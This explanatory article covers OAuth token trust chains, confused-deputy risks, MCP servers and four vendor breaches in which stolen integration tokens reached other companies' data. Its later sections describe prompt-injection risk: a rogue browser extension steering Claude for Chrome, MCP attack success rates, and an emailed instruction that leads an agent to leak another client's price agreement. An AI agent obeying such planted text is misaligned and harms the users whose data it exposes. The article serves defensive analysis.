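# Transitive trust in API integrations: how connecting AI agents to several business platforms widens attack paths

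## What a connection between two business platforms consists of

An integration is a standing connection through which one online service reads or changes data in another. For example, a customer database copies meetings from the staff calendar, or a code-hosting service posts to a chat channel when a build fails. Increasingly, the service at one end is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its next action. The agent reads mail, looks up customer records and opens support tickets for an employee. Nobody has to log in each time, because the connected service holds a credential that the other service accepts until it expires or someone revokes it.

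The company at the other end of a connection usually has connections of its own, so an attacker who takes over one service can sometimes use its credentials to enter a second, and from there a third. This is the problem of transitive trust. How far an attacker gets depends on what each credential permits, where it is stored, and what makes it stop working.

### From the consent screen to a call weeks later

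Most of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator authorize an application to act in another service without giving it a password. Before OAuth, applications commonly asked for the password itself, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. A user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which locked out all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected. OAuth gives each application a separate credential that limits what the application can do and expires after a set time.

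Suppose an employee of a manufacturing firm links an AI assistant to the company's Google-hosted mailbox. In the standard's terms, the employee is the resource owner and the assistant is the client. Google's login and consent service is the authorization server, and its mail API, which programs use to read mail, is the resource server. The assistant's vendor has already registered the application with Google and received a client ID and a client secret, which is in effect the application's password.

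When the employee clicks "connect mailbox", the assistant sends the browser to Google with a list of the permissions it requests. Google checks the employee's login, including a second factor if the firm requires one, and shows a consent screen. If the employee agrees, Google sends the browser back to the vendor with an authorization code, which the vendor's server exchanges for two tokens. The server sends the access token, which usually works for about an hour, with each call to the mail API. It sends the refresh token, which lasts longer, only to the authorization server, to get a new access token. Google tells developers to store the refresh token for future use, so it ends up on the vendor's servers. Google also keeps a record, called the grant, of the permissions this employee gave this application in this account.

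Three weeks later the employee is on holiday and the assistant runs its scheduled summary of the inbox. The old access token has expired, so the vendor's server uses the refresh token to get a new one and reads the mail, with no browser open and no person present. The connection is designed to work this way, and an agent with long-running tasks can hardly do without it. The Agentic AI Foundation expects agents to make such offline authorization more common. The vendor therefore holds a working credential for another firm's mailbox, and very likely one for each of its other customers.

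### Scopes and bearer tokens

A scope is a named set of actions and data that a token permits. One Google access token can grant different degrees of access to several APIs, but a token scoped only to the calendar does not give access to the address book. The application chooses which scopes to request, and the user can only agree or refuse. Google advises developers to request a permission when a feature needs it, such as when the user first presses a button to save an event to the calendar. Many applications have a reason to request everything at the start, because users may give up at each further consent screen. If the assistant only summarises mail, a token that also allows sending and deleting is over-scoped, meaning that it permits more than the task needs. The mail API cannot detect this because it checks only whether the token permits a request, not whether the application needs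 the permission.

Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The companion standard by Jones and Hardt (2012) defines them by exactly this property: the holder need not prove possession of a cryptographic key. A copy in an attacker's hands is as good as the original. (Sender-bound tokens, which work only together with such a key, are the alternative.)

A stolen refresh token is more useful to an attacker than a stolen access token. According to the January 2025 security guidance from the IETF, the standards body behind OAuth, a refresh token represents all the access the user granted to the client, and anyone who can replay it can obtain new access tokens at will. If the client can keep a secret, as a vendor's server can, the standard lets only that client use the refresh token, so a thief also needs the client secret. This helps a good deal if a token leaks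 alone, say into a log file, but much less against an intruder inside the vendor's systems, because the application must be able to reach both the token and the secret to work.

Desktop programs and other clients that cannot keep a secret need a different safeguard. The IETF accepts rotation as one option, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token at every use and cancels the old one. If a thief and the rightful client both use the same token, the second to do so will present a cancelled one. The server cannot determine which one is the thief, so it revokes the active token as well. According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, the company's identity platform also issues a new refresh token at each use, but it does not revoke the old one and relies on the application to delete it securely.

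### Why a new password may not stop a stolen token

After a break-in, most people change the password and perhaps turn on a second login factor. Both measures protect the login, but a stolen token lets the thief skip it. The authorization server checks the second factor when the employee signs in to give consent. Exchanging a refresh token for an access token normally requires no new sign-in, so a second factor added after the break-in does not stop the thief.

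Whether a new password cuts off existing tokens depends on the platform. Under IETF guidance, authorization servers "MAY" revoke refresh tokens after a password change, but they are not required to. According to Microsoft's documentation, the refresh token of a client that can store a secret securely still works after a user changes the password or resets it through self-service. It also survives an administrator's reset in the Azure portal, but not one in the Entra admin center or the Microsoft 365 admin center. Explicitly revoking the user's refresh tokens invalidates the token in every case. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, but each use brings a new one, so an assistant in regular use can keep its access beyond that.

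Google is stricter about mail. *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* states that a new password invalidates both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes, except scripts built on Apps Script, Google's own automation tool. Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*, a guide from a company that sells integration software, also ties the password rule to tokens that include Gmail scopes. It lists the other usual reasons a Google refresh token stops working: the user removes the application, nobody uses the token for six months, or the user exceeds 100 live tokens for the same application.

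In the example above, a new password would cut the assistant off from the Google mailbox. The assistant would probably keep its access if the grant covered only the calendar, and might keep it if the mailbox were with Microsoft. A defender who needs to be sure that access has ended should revoke the grant or the tokens, and handle the password separately.

Access can also continue for a time after an administrator starts to revoke it, as Microsoft warns. One reason is that some access tokens carry their own signed authorization data. A resource server can accept such a token without checking with the authorization server, so the token may keep working until it expires.

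### Four forms of access

The mailbox link is a permission that one employee delegates to the assistant. The assistant can reach what that employee can reach, within the scopes on the consent screen. Each grant is fairly small, but a firm with a thousand employees can accumulate thousands of them without anyone deciding that it should.

An administrator can instead approve an application once for the whole organisation. Depending on the type of permission, this may only spare employees the consent screen, with the application still acting for one signed-in person at a time, or it may let the application open every mailbox in the firm with no employee involved. A single stolen credential can do far more damage in the second case, so a reviewer has to check which type of permission was granted.

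An integration account is a non-human account that a connected service uses in a platform. Google's version, the service account, has a generated email address and a pair of cryptographic keys. The application signs a request with the private key and receives an access token without asking a user for consent. Hardt's standard has a corresponding grant type, client credentials, for an application that acts on its own behalf. Because such an account does not depend on any one employee's login, it is reliable but also easy to forget when the person who set it up leaves.

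The static API key is the simplest and oldest form, a long string that the platform accepts with every call, with no consent screen, no refresh and often no expiry date. It is still common with AI agents. *MCP's identity crisis*, a developer's blog post (peteski22, 2025), shows that Grafana, GitHub and Stripe had users configure their official servers for agents with a service account token, a personal access token and a secret key respectively. The fact that a credential is a key reveals little about whose authority it carries. The Grafana token carries the authority of an integration account, and the GitHub token that of a person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys. When agents share a key, the platform's log shows the key but not which agent used it.

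| Form of access | Whose authority it carries | Who can see it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission from one user | That user's, within the scopes | The user, in the account settings; administrators, where the platform gives them a list | The user or an administrator |
| Permission from an administrator for the organisation | Every user's, or the application's own | Administrators; employees often cannot | Administrators |
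| Integration account | Whatever roles the account has | Administrators of the platform or project that contains it | The same administrators, by disabling the account or its keys |
| Static API key | That of the person or account behind the key | Its creator and often administrators, on the issuing platform; copies elsewhere appear on no list | The creator or an administrator, by deleting the key, which cuts off every program that shares it |

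### MCP and the server in the middle

An agent reaches each outside platform through a connector. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI applications call tools on outside servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which announced the current version, put downloads of the protocol's developer kits at over 400 million a month. The AI application contains an MCP client, which looks up what a server offers and then calls its tools, such as "search mail" or "create ticket". The server can run on the user's computer or remotely as a network service. A remote server often acts as both a resource server, which accepts a token from the agent, and a client, which holds a different token for the service behind it, such as GitHub or Salesforce. The MCP specification requires a server to accept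 only tokens meant for its own use and forbids it from passing them on.

The specification covers the second token in much less detail. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, found that the step from the MCP server to the platform behind it was not fully standardised and often relied on custom code. In May 2026, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) still described companies as improvising this step. The authorization changes in Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) tighten the exchange between the client and the MCP server's authorization server, but do not settle how the MCP server should obtain access to the platform behind it.

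Servers in this middle position are not rare. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet and found 7,973 live remote servers. About 41% required no authentication, 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on static tokens or keys. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 41% figure probably overstates the problem. Of the 119 OAuth servers they examined in depth, 81 held delegated access to another service. These 119 were the ones that outsiders could register with and test, so the proportion may differ among servers behind corporate access controls.

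### Transitive trust among three companies

The mailbox example can be extended to include a third company. The manufacturer lets the assistant's vendor read its mail, and the vendor has hired a monitoring company to watch its servers for faults. The monitoring company has an integration account that can read the vendor's database, which contains the customers' refresh tokens and, in a configuration table, the application's client secret. An attacker who takes over the monitoring company can use the tokens and the secret to open the manufacturer's mailbox. The manufacturer never chose to trust the monitoring company and has probably never heard of it. Its own list of grants shows only the assistant.

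In transitive trust, A trusts B and B trusts C, so control of C can give access to A. The breach at the web-hosting company Vercel followed such a chain.

Trust passes along a chain only where the access at one link is enough to obtain or operate the credential for the next. If the monitoring account could read only error counts, the path would end at the vendor. Permissions do not always shrink along the chain. The monitoring company had read-only access to a database, but if one of the tokens in that database allows sending mail, anyone with that access can send mail as an employee of the manufacturer. Someone who reviewed each link separately might find nothing alarming in either.

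OAuth passes none of this to the mail service, which receives only a valid token from a known application. Otsuka and colleagues judge that the standard handles delegation over one hop well but has no way to chain several hops. South uses "transitive trust" for a related problem, in which one agent hands part of a task to another and the service at the end of the chain should be able to verify the whole path back to the user who started it. South also points out that platforms today often log an agent's call as if the user had made it, and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. Such tokens would make the logs more accurate, but they would not have kept out the monitoring company's intruder.

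### The confused deputy

In the three-company example, the attacker took a credential and used it directly. An attacker can also abuse a chain without taking a credential. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic description of this method, recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

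The user stole nothing, and the compiler worked as written. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and its own licence for the directory, with no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority for them.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could check file names, but the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and some requests to write in its directory might be legitimate. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file,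 which the user did not have.

Connectors can easily recreate the compiler's position. For example, a support assistant open to all staff might reach the customer database through an integration account with access to every record. A trainee who has no login for that database could ask the assistant for a client's contract terms and get them. The database would check the integration account's permissions, which are in order, but nobody would check the trainee's. If the connector instead used a token belonging to whoever asked, the request would fail. That design is close to what Hardy wanted. An AI agent may also act on requests that no user made, because it may follow instructions in a document or email it reads (prompt injection).

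Model Context Protocol documentation lists the confused deputy as a risk for MCP servers that act as proxies for other services. Its rule against passing tokens on is sound, because it prevents a token for one service from being used to access another. But the server then needs its own authorization for the service behind it and must keep track of whose request it is serving.

Stealing a credential and misdirecting the program that holds it call for different defences. A thief can call the platform from anywhere and do anything the token's scopes allow, including things the original application was never built to do. Binding the token to its sender may prevent this misuse, and revoking the token ends it. An attacker who misdirects a program doesn't need to hold the token, because the program makes the calls itself, from its usual servers and with its own key. The attacker can get only what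 the program can be led to do and return. Revoking the token stops this too, but the next token issued to the program will be open to the same abuse until someone narrows the program's permissions or makes it check who is asking. An attack path can also combine the two, for instance when an attacker leads a program to disclose a credential it can read and then uses that credential elsewhere.

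## How four breaches passed from one company's integration into other companies' data

Between March 2025 and June 2026, attackers broke into four software vendors (Salesloft, Gainsight, Context.ai and Klue) and then read data that other companies kept on other platforms. The vendors sold different products, but each had standing access to its customers' or users' accounts. As far as anyone has disclosed, the attackers stole credentials and used them directly, and did not need to trick a connected program. The companies have explained some steps in the attacks in detail and others hardly at all, and for some of the steps they left unexplained, the only account comes from the attackers.

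### Salesloft Drift: from a chat agent's tokens to cloud keys

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass promising ones to sales staff. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. A company could connect Drift to Salesforce, the customer database. Drift then held a token for that company's Salesforce instance, a separate copy of the database with the company's own users and records.

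The attackers had been inside Salesloft for months before they used a customer's token. According to a company statement reported by The Hacker News (2025), they had access to its account on GitHub, which hosts source code, from March to June 2025. The account let them download code from several repositories, add a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, also found that someone had looked around the Salesloft and Drift applications to a limited extent in the same months. The attackers then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had issued to Drift.

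CyberScoop reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or how they reached AWS. Source code often contains forgotten cloud keys, so the attackers may have found an AWS key in the code they downloaded, but this is unconfirmed. Only Salesloft could have found the link between the two systems beforehand. GitHub lists an organisation's members and workflows, and AWS records which accounts and keys are allowed to read which data stores, but Drift's customers could not see either.

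The theft from customers ran from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, describes how the attackers first counted the records of each type in an instance and then exported them in bulk. The report does not list the tokens' scopes, but the attackers' queries show that a token let its holder read customer accounts, sales in progress, user details and support cases. That is a lot of access for a chat agent, though one that answers customers' questions may have a use for most of it.

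A customer's administrators could have seen this link in two places. Drift's settings page listed the outside platforms the customer had connected, and Salesforce recorded the Drift app and the account it used to connect. An administrator could have learned from either record that Drift could read the database, but not that Drift kept the token in an AWS environment or who could get into that environment.

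The attackers then searched the exported data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large datasets. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. Support cases are a good place to look because they are free text, and people paste all sorts of things into them when asking for help. A stolen key carries whatever permissions its owner gave it, regardless of the scopes of the Drift token. Read access to a sales database can therefore lead to full control of a cloud account.

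An administrator could have reviewed every application connected to Salesforce, and every scope, without learning that a support case from two years ago contained a working cloud key. Finding such a key requires scanning the text of the records, for which Larsen and colleagues recommend TruffleHog, a program that looks for strings shaped like credentials. They observed the attackers' search but do not report how many keys the attackers then used, so it is unclear how often the attackers reached systems beyond Salesforce.

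Google's report of 26 August repeated Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google withdrew that statement two days later. The attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration that connected Drift to mailboxes. On 9 August they had used these tokens to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its package of mail, calendar and documents for businesses. The attackers could reach only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not the rest of the customer's domain. The connection was visible to the mailbox's owner and, where Google gives them a list, to the Workspace administrators. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly compromised.

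Counts of the victims differ. The security company Obsidian Security says the attackers used Drift tokens against more than 700 companies. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives about 760 Salesforce instances and 1.5 billion records, figures that came from the attackers. By early September, when The Hacker News reported Salesloft's findings, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The low number of confirmations is not surprising, since many companies have no duty to announce the loss of business contact details. The figure of 700 is a reasonable estimate of how many companies the attackers reached, but they did not necessarily find a usable key at each one. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

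### Gainsight: a second vendor and a disputed link to the Drift theft

Gainsight sells software that helps companies keep their business customers, and its apps read the customers' records in Salesforce. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) reports that Gainsight confirmed at the time that it was one of the companies that lost data in the earlier theft through Drift. The exposed data included contact details, licensing information and, as Obsidian Security notes, support-case records.

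On 19 November 2025 Salesforce noticed unusual activity from Gainsight's apps and began revoking their access the next day. Mitiga's *Scattered Lapsus Shiny Hunters Strikes Salesforce Again* cites reports of unauthorized calls through the Gainsight app since early November. Salesforce told customers that outsiders might have accessed some companies' data through the app's connection, and that it had found no flaw in its own platform. The credential at this hop was thus the standing access each customer had given Gainsight, and it covered whatever the customer had let Gainsight read.

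Austin Larsen, lead author of Google's Drift report, said that Google knew of "more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances", according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. The number that lost data could be lower, because an instance can have had the app connected during the attack without losing any. ShinyHunters, an extortion group that took responsibility, claimed about 285 instances.

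The evidence that the Drift theft led to the Gainsight breach is weaker than several news reports suggest. An executive quoted by Security Boulevard, for example, said that Salesloft's breach exposed Gainsight and that Gainsight's exposed more than 200 others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the link between the two breaches to a claim by ShinyHunters, who told the news site BleepingComputer that they had entered Gainsight with secrets from the Drift attack. Neither Gainsight nor Mandiant appears to have confirmed this publicly.

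The claim is plausible. Gainsight lost support cases in August, the attackers searched such records for passwords and keys, and three months later someone misused Gainsight's connections. But an extortion group benefits from seeming to have a chain of access that nobody can break, and attackers could also have entered Gainsight by an unrelated route. If the claim is true, at least one secret exposed in August still worked in the autumn. Nobody has named that secret, said what it permitted, or explained how it led to the access that Gainsight held for its customers, so the link from Drift to Gainsight is best described as the attackers' claim.

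The records that could have shown the links were split between companies. A customer's Salesforce administrators could see that Gainsight's app had access to their data. Only Gainsight could see that its own Salesforce instance was open to Drift, and only a scan of its support cases could have shown whether they contained a working secret. If the attackers' account is right, a Gainsight customer that had never used Drift, and had checked that no employee did, would still have been exposed.

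### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's "Allow All"

In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a product in which AI agents help build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Individuals could sign up on their own. One feature let the agents act in a user's other applications through an outside service that Context.ai does not name. The web-hosting company Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to the statement, Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad permissions in the company's Google Workspace.

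Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the environment down. Only in April, after Vercel shared information, did the company realise that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment could not cancel any tokens the intruder had already copied, because Google, not Context.ai, decides whether to accept them. According to Context.ai, the intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

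Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the chain in its security bulletin. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, moved from there into a Vercel environment, and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that Vercel passes to a customer's program when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys.

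The bulletin does not explain two of these steps. A token can let an application read mail and files, but it is not a login, and neither company says how the attacker used one to take control of the whole account. Neither statement lists the scopes granted under "Allow All", which would help to explain this. It is also unclear how the attacker got from the Google account into Vercel's systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) considers three possibilities, each of which would need a different fix: the Google account was also the login for internal systems, the attacker found credentials in mail or documents, or the attacker got in through another connected tool.

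Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value afterwards. The attacker obtained the unmarked variables. According to Trend Micro, variables were unmarked by default, and customers had to mark each one themselves. It estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. Each key among them gives access to another service, within the limits set by that service's owner. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key which, the customer said, had never existed outside Vercel. If the report is accurate, at least one key had already leaked nine days before Vercel announced the breach. Trend Micro treats the report as a single customer's account.

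Nobody has published a victim count for this case. Vercel first identified what it called a limited subset of customers and later added a small number of accounts. Its wider search also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident, so not every suspicious account counts toward the total. A seller on a criminal forum claimed affiliation with ShinyHunters and offered about 580 employee records, among other things, but known members of the group denied involvement.

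Most reports begin with a step inferred by a third party, the security firm Hudson Rock, which collects data that criminals have stolen from infected computers. Its Infostealers article, *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context AI*, describes the logs of a machine used by a Context.ai employee with sensitive access. The user had searched for and downloaded cheats for the game Roblox, and in February 2026 the machine was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords and login sessions. Trend Micro marks the infection as "confirmed" and names Context.ai's bulletin as one of its sources. But Context.ai's statement mentions only unauthorized access to AWS, not malware or an employee's computer. The logs are good evidence that the infection happened, and the timing fits, but the statement does not establish that the infection gave the attacker access to AWS.

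Early reconstructions of a breach can change substantially. In its article, Trend Micro first dated the original compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attackers 22 months, then corrected the date to February 2026, which gave them about two months. It also withdrew its description of a platform-wide exposure of customers' secrets.

CyberScoop reported that each company has put some of the blame on the other. Their accounts are factually compatible, because the attack needed both a stolen token at Context.ai and a broad grant at Vercel. Of the two, Vercel could have seen only the grant in advance. The employee could find it in the Google account's settings, and Vercel's Workspace administrators could look for the application among those that staff had authorized. The application had hundreds of users across many organizations, so Vercel later published its ID to let other administrators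 check for it. A purchasing department's list of suppliers would not have revealed the connection, because Vercel had bought nothing from Context.ai.

Vercel's customers could not see the employee's grant. They could see only which of their own variables were not marked "sensitive", so the only step in the attack they could act on was the last one, from a readable variable to the service it gave access to.

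### Klue: a code change that collected tokens

Klue, a Vancouver company, gathers information about its customers' competitors and presents it to the customers' sales teams. Its Battlecards product connected to nine platforms, including Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls. Klue ran these connections through an integration service that used each customer's tokens.

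On 11 June 2026 an attacker used a GitHub personal access token to add unauthorized code to that service, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). Such a token carries its creator's authority, and this one evidently allowed changes to code running on Klue's live systems. The added code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Klue shut off the affected parts of the service the next morning, after a warning from Salesforce.

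Because this method ran code inside the service rather than stealing tokens from storage, it could read any token the service used, and encrypting the stored copies would probably have made little difference. The critical permission was the right to change the program that handled the tokens, which a review of Klue's connections to customer platforms would not have revealed.

Klue's first public account described the entry point differently. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports a statement by the chief executive, Jason Smith, about a compromised "legacy credential" associated with an integration service. Huntress (2026), a security company that was also a victim, wrote that Klue had created the credential to test an integration, then abandoned the project without disabling it. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer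 data are deleting it* dates the credential to a limited pilot in 2022 and adds that Klue had not identified who had received it or why it still worked. FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, called it a service-account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert*.

These descriptions may all refer to the same credential. A GitHub token that someone created in 2022 for a pilot and then forgot would be both a legacy credential and a personal access token. Klue does not say this in its summary of CrowdStrike's findings. It described a "previously compromised" token, said that CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker had obtained it, and mentioned disabling more than one token. The old pilot credential may instead have given the attacker initial access, and the GitHub token may have come later. CrowdStrike's finding about the mechanism deserves more weight because its investigators had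 access to logs, backups and the engineering team. The 2022 date comes from what Klue told its customers before that investigation ended.

A reviewer who reads "legacy credential associated with an integration service" might look for old accounts on the connected platforms. CrowdStrike's finding is a reason to check GitHub and who can change the code that handles tokens. The token's creator could have found it in GitHub's settings, and Klue's GitHub administrators may have been able to see it. Klue's customers could see only their side of the connection, in Salesforce's record of connected apps and in Klue's settings.

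The attackers used the tokens to query customers' platforms directly. Martin's *Salesforce OAuth Attacks Are Getting Worse* summarises findings from the security company ReliaQuest. ReliaQuest saw the attackers sign in as the integration accounts that customers had set up for Klue, generate tokens and extract records with automated scripts over about 24 hours. This is consistent with exchanging refresh tokens for access tokens. How much data each customer lost depended largely on what the integration account could read.

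Huntress had connected both Salesforce and Gong. It found that the attackers had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Salesforce, and information about Huntress employees from Gong. It reported no stolen passwords or product data. One published file had a name that suggested Stripe payment records, but it contained only dates because Huntress had installed the Stripe integration and never used it. Huntress concludes that the attackers exported everything they could read. LastPass, which makes a password manager, had connected the same two platforms. The attackers took Salesforce data, including support cases, but LastPass found no evidence that anyone had read its Gong data.

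None of these accounts describes the attackers moving on to the cloud systems of Klue's customers, as happened in the Drift case. The attackers, who called themselves Icarus, demanded money to keep the data private. Someone could still search the data for keys later, since the stolen records include support cases and at least one other group says it has copies.

The figure of 195 affected organisations comes from that other group. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the group claimed to have taken the data from Icarus and posted the number on its own website while demanding payment from the companies on its list. Huntress said the list had nearly 200 names and called the group's claims unverified. Klue told customers that, according to Icarus, the second group had only samples of data for some of them. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* gives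 the 195 as an allegation and counts roughly two dozen companies that had come forward.

The best-supported figure is about two dozen confirmed victims, though the true number may be considerably higher. Klue has hundreds of customers, and the group's list could be largely right even though it had a reason to exaggerate. But a Klue customer was not necessarily a victim. SecurityWeek reports that Autodesk, a customer that might not have used the Salesforce connection, was unaffected. The lists of named victims also differ. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) includes ReliaQuest, whereas The Next Web reports that ReliaQuest does not use Klue and discovered the breach while monitoring its own customers' systems.

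### The four chains compared

In each case, an administrator could have found the connection to the vendor but not the weakness behind it. The table shows what attackers used at each stage and who could have seen the connection beforehand.

| Breach | Way into the vendor | Credential used against other companies | What it opened | Who could have seen the link | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
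| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | GitHub account, then AWS; Salesloft did not explain how | Customers' tokens for Salesforce and, in a few cases, Google mail | Salesforce records, which the attackers searched for cloud keys and passwords | Customers' administrators, in Drift's settings and in Salesforce; keys in support cases appeared on no list | More than 700 by estimate; 22 had confirmed by early September 2025 |
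| Gainsight, November 2025 | Unknown; ShinyHunters claim to have used secrets from the Drift theft | The access that customers had given to Gainsight's apps | Customers' Salesforce data | Customers' administrators, in Salesforce; only Gainsight could see its own link to Drift | More than 200 instances "potentially affected"; attackers claim about 285 |
| Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | AWS environment; Hudson Rock points to malware on an employee's computer | One Vercel employee's Google token, with "Allow All" permissions | The employee's Google and Vercel accounts, then customers' environment variables | The employee and Vercel's Google administrators | Vercel and a limited number of its customers; no published count |
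| Klue, June 2026 | GitHub personal access token of unknown origin | Customers' tokens, which added code collected | Salesforce data and, for some customers, Gong data | Customers' administrators, in Klue's settings and in Salesforce; only Klue could see the GitHub token | About two dozen confirmed; attackers claim 195 |

Case reports like these cannot show how often such connections go unabused. We know about the four breaches because attackers succeeded and then a platform noticed, a victim spoke up or a criminal group advertised the breach. Nobody writes a report on an integration that ran for five years without trouble, or on a stolen token that had already expired. A firm with a hundred integrations therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how likely any one integration is to be abused next year.

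Attackers may not use every token they steal in a breach. Google advised Drift's customers to distrust every token, but found that the attackers had read mail in only a very small number of accounts. LastPass lost data through one of its two connections to Klue and apparently not through the other. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many connections each vendor had and how many stolen tokens went unused, and the statements from Klue and Context.ai include neither number.

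It is also unclear from these cases whether AI features mattered. Drift is an AI chat agent, and Context.ai's product let AI agents act in other applications, but the attackers are not reported to have sent the chat agent a malicious message or tricked an agent into disclosing anything. They took tokens and called the platforms with their own programs, and the same tokens taken from a plain calendar-synchronising tool would have given them the same access.

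AI may have contributed indirectly. An agent that works across many applications has a reason to request broad access, and the "Allow All" grant at Vercel belonged to a product of that kind. One such grant does not show that AI products generally receive wider permissions than other software. Showing that would require comparing the permissions granted to many products of both kinds, including the great majority that have not been attacked. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, also said that he strongly suspected the attackers of using AI to move faster. He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but skilled people with good scripts might also show both.

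## What changes when one AI agent is connected to several platforms

An ordinary integration does one job, such as posting failed builds from a code-hosting service to a chat channel, and a programmer decides in advance which data moves, in which direction and when. An AI agent decides what to read and change as it works, and its user will often link it to several platforms. The agent then holds permissions on all of those platforms, and text it reads can influence how it uses those permissions. The user's login to the agent also gives access to everything linked to it.

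### Pooled permissions

Suppose the employee at the manufacturer connects the assistant to the company's customer database, documents, code and chat service as well as the mailbox. Each of the five consent screens describes only one platform, but whoever controls the assistant can do everything the five tokens permit, in any order.

A flaw called ClaudeBleed illustrates this. It affected Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's assistant work in services such as Gmail and Google Drive. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the extension could not reliably distinguish the user's requests from a malicious script's. Another extension in the same browser could therefore ask Claude to read mail, fetch Drive files or copy private code from GitHub, depending on which tools the user had enabled. The other extension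 needed no token for any of those services.

The number of possible routes between platforms grows much faster than the number of connections. A route exists when the agent can read from one platform and write to another. An agent that can read and write on all n platforms creates up to n(n − 1) directed routes, because each platform can be a source for the n − 1 others. That makes 20 routes for five platforms and 90 for ten. Connecting a sixth platform to an agent that already has five adds up to ten routes.

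This is an upper bound because few agents can read and write everywhere. If an agent can read from r platforms, write to w, and do both on b, the number of routes is rw − b. An assistant that reads all five of the manufacturer's platforms but writes only in mail and chat has 5 × 2 − 2 = 8 routes. Some of these are of little use to an attacker, since an outsider gains nothing from a post in an internal chat channel they can't read. Others are blocked if the agent handles each platform in a separate session, or if a person must approve each write.

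In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured how much extra connections help an attacker who controls one of an agent's MCP servers. Attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases when the hostile server was the only one, 58.4% with two servers, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. From two servers to five, the maximum number of routes rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, but the success rate rises by only about a third. An attacker needs just one working route, so the number of routes is a better guide to how much a reviewer has to check than to an attack's chance of success. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's models.

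### How a message in one platform can move data out of another

An attacker can exploit the agent's access by sending an email, without controlling a server or the user's browser. Suppose an outsider emails the manufacturer a price enquiry containing text that reads like an instruction to an assistant. The employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The agent reads the enquiry, follows the instruction, looks up another client's price agreement in the customer database and includes it in the reply. It could equally have sent the agreement through a calendar invitation or a link to a shared file.

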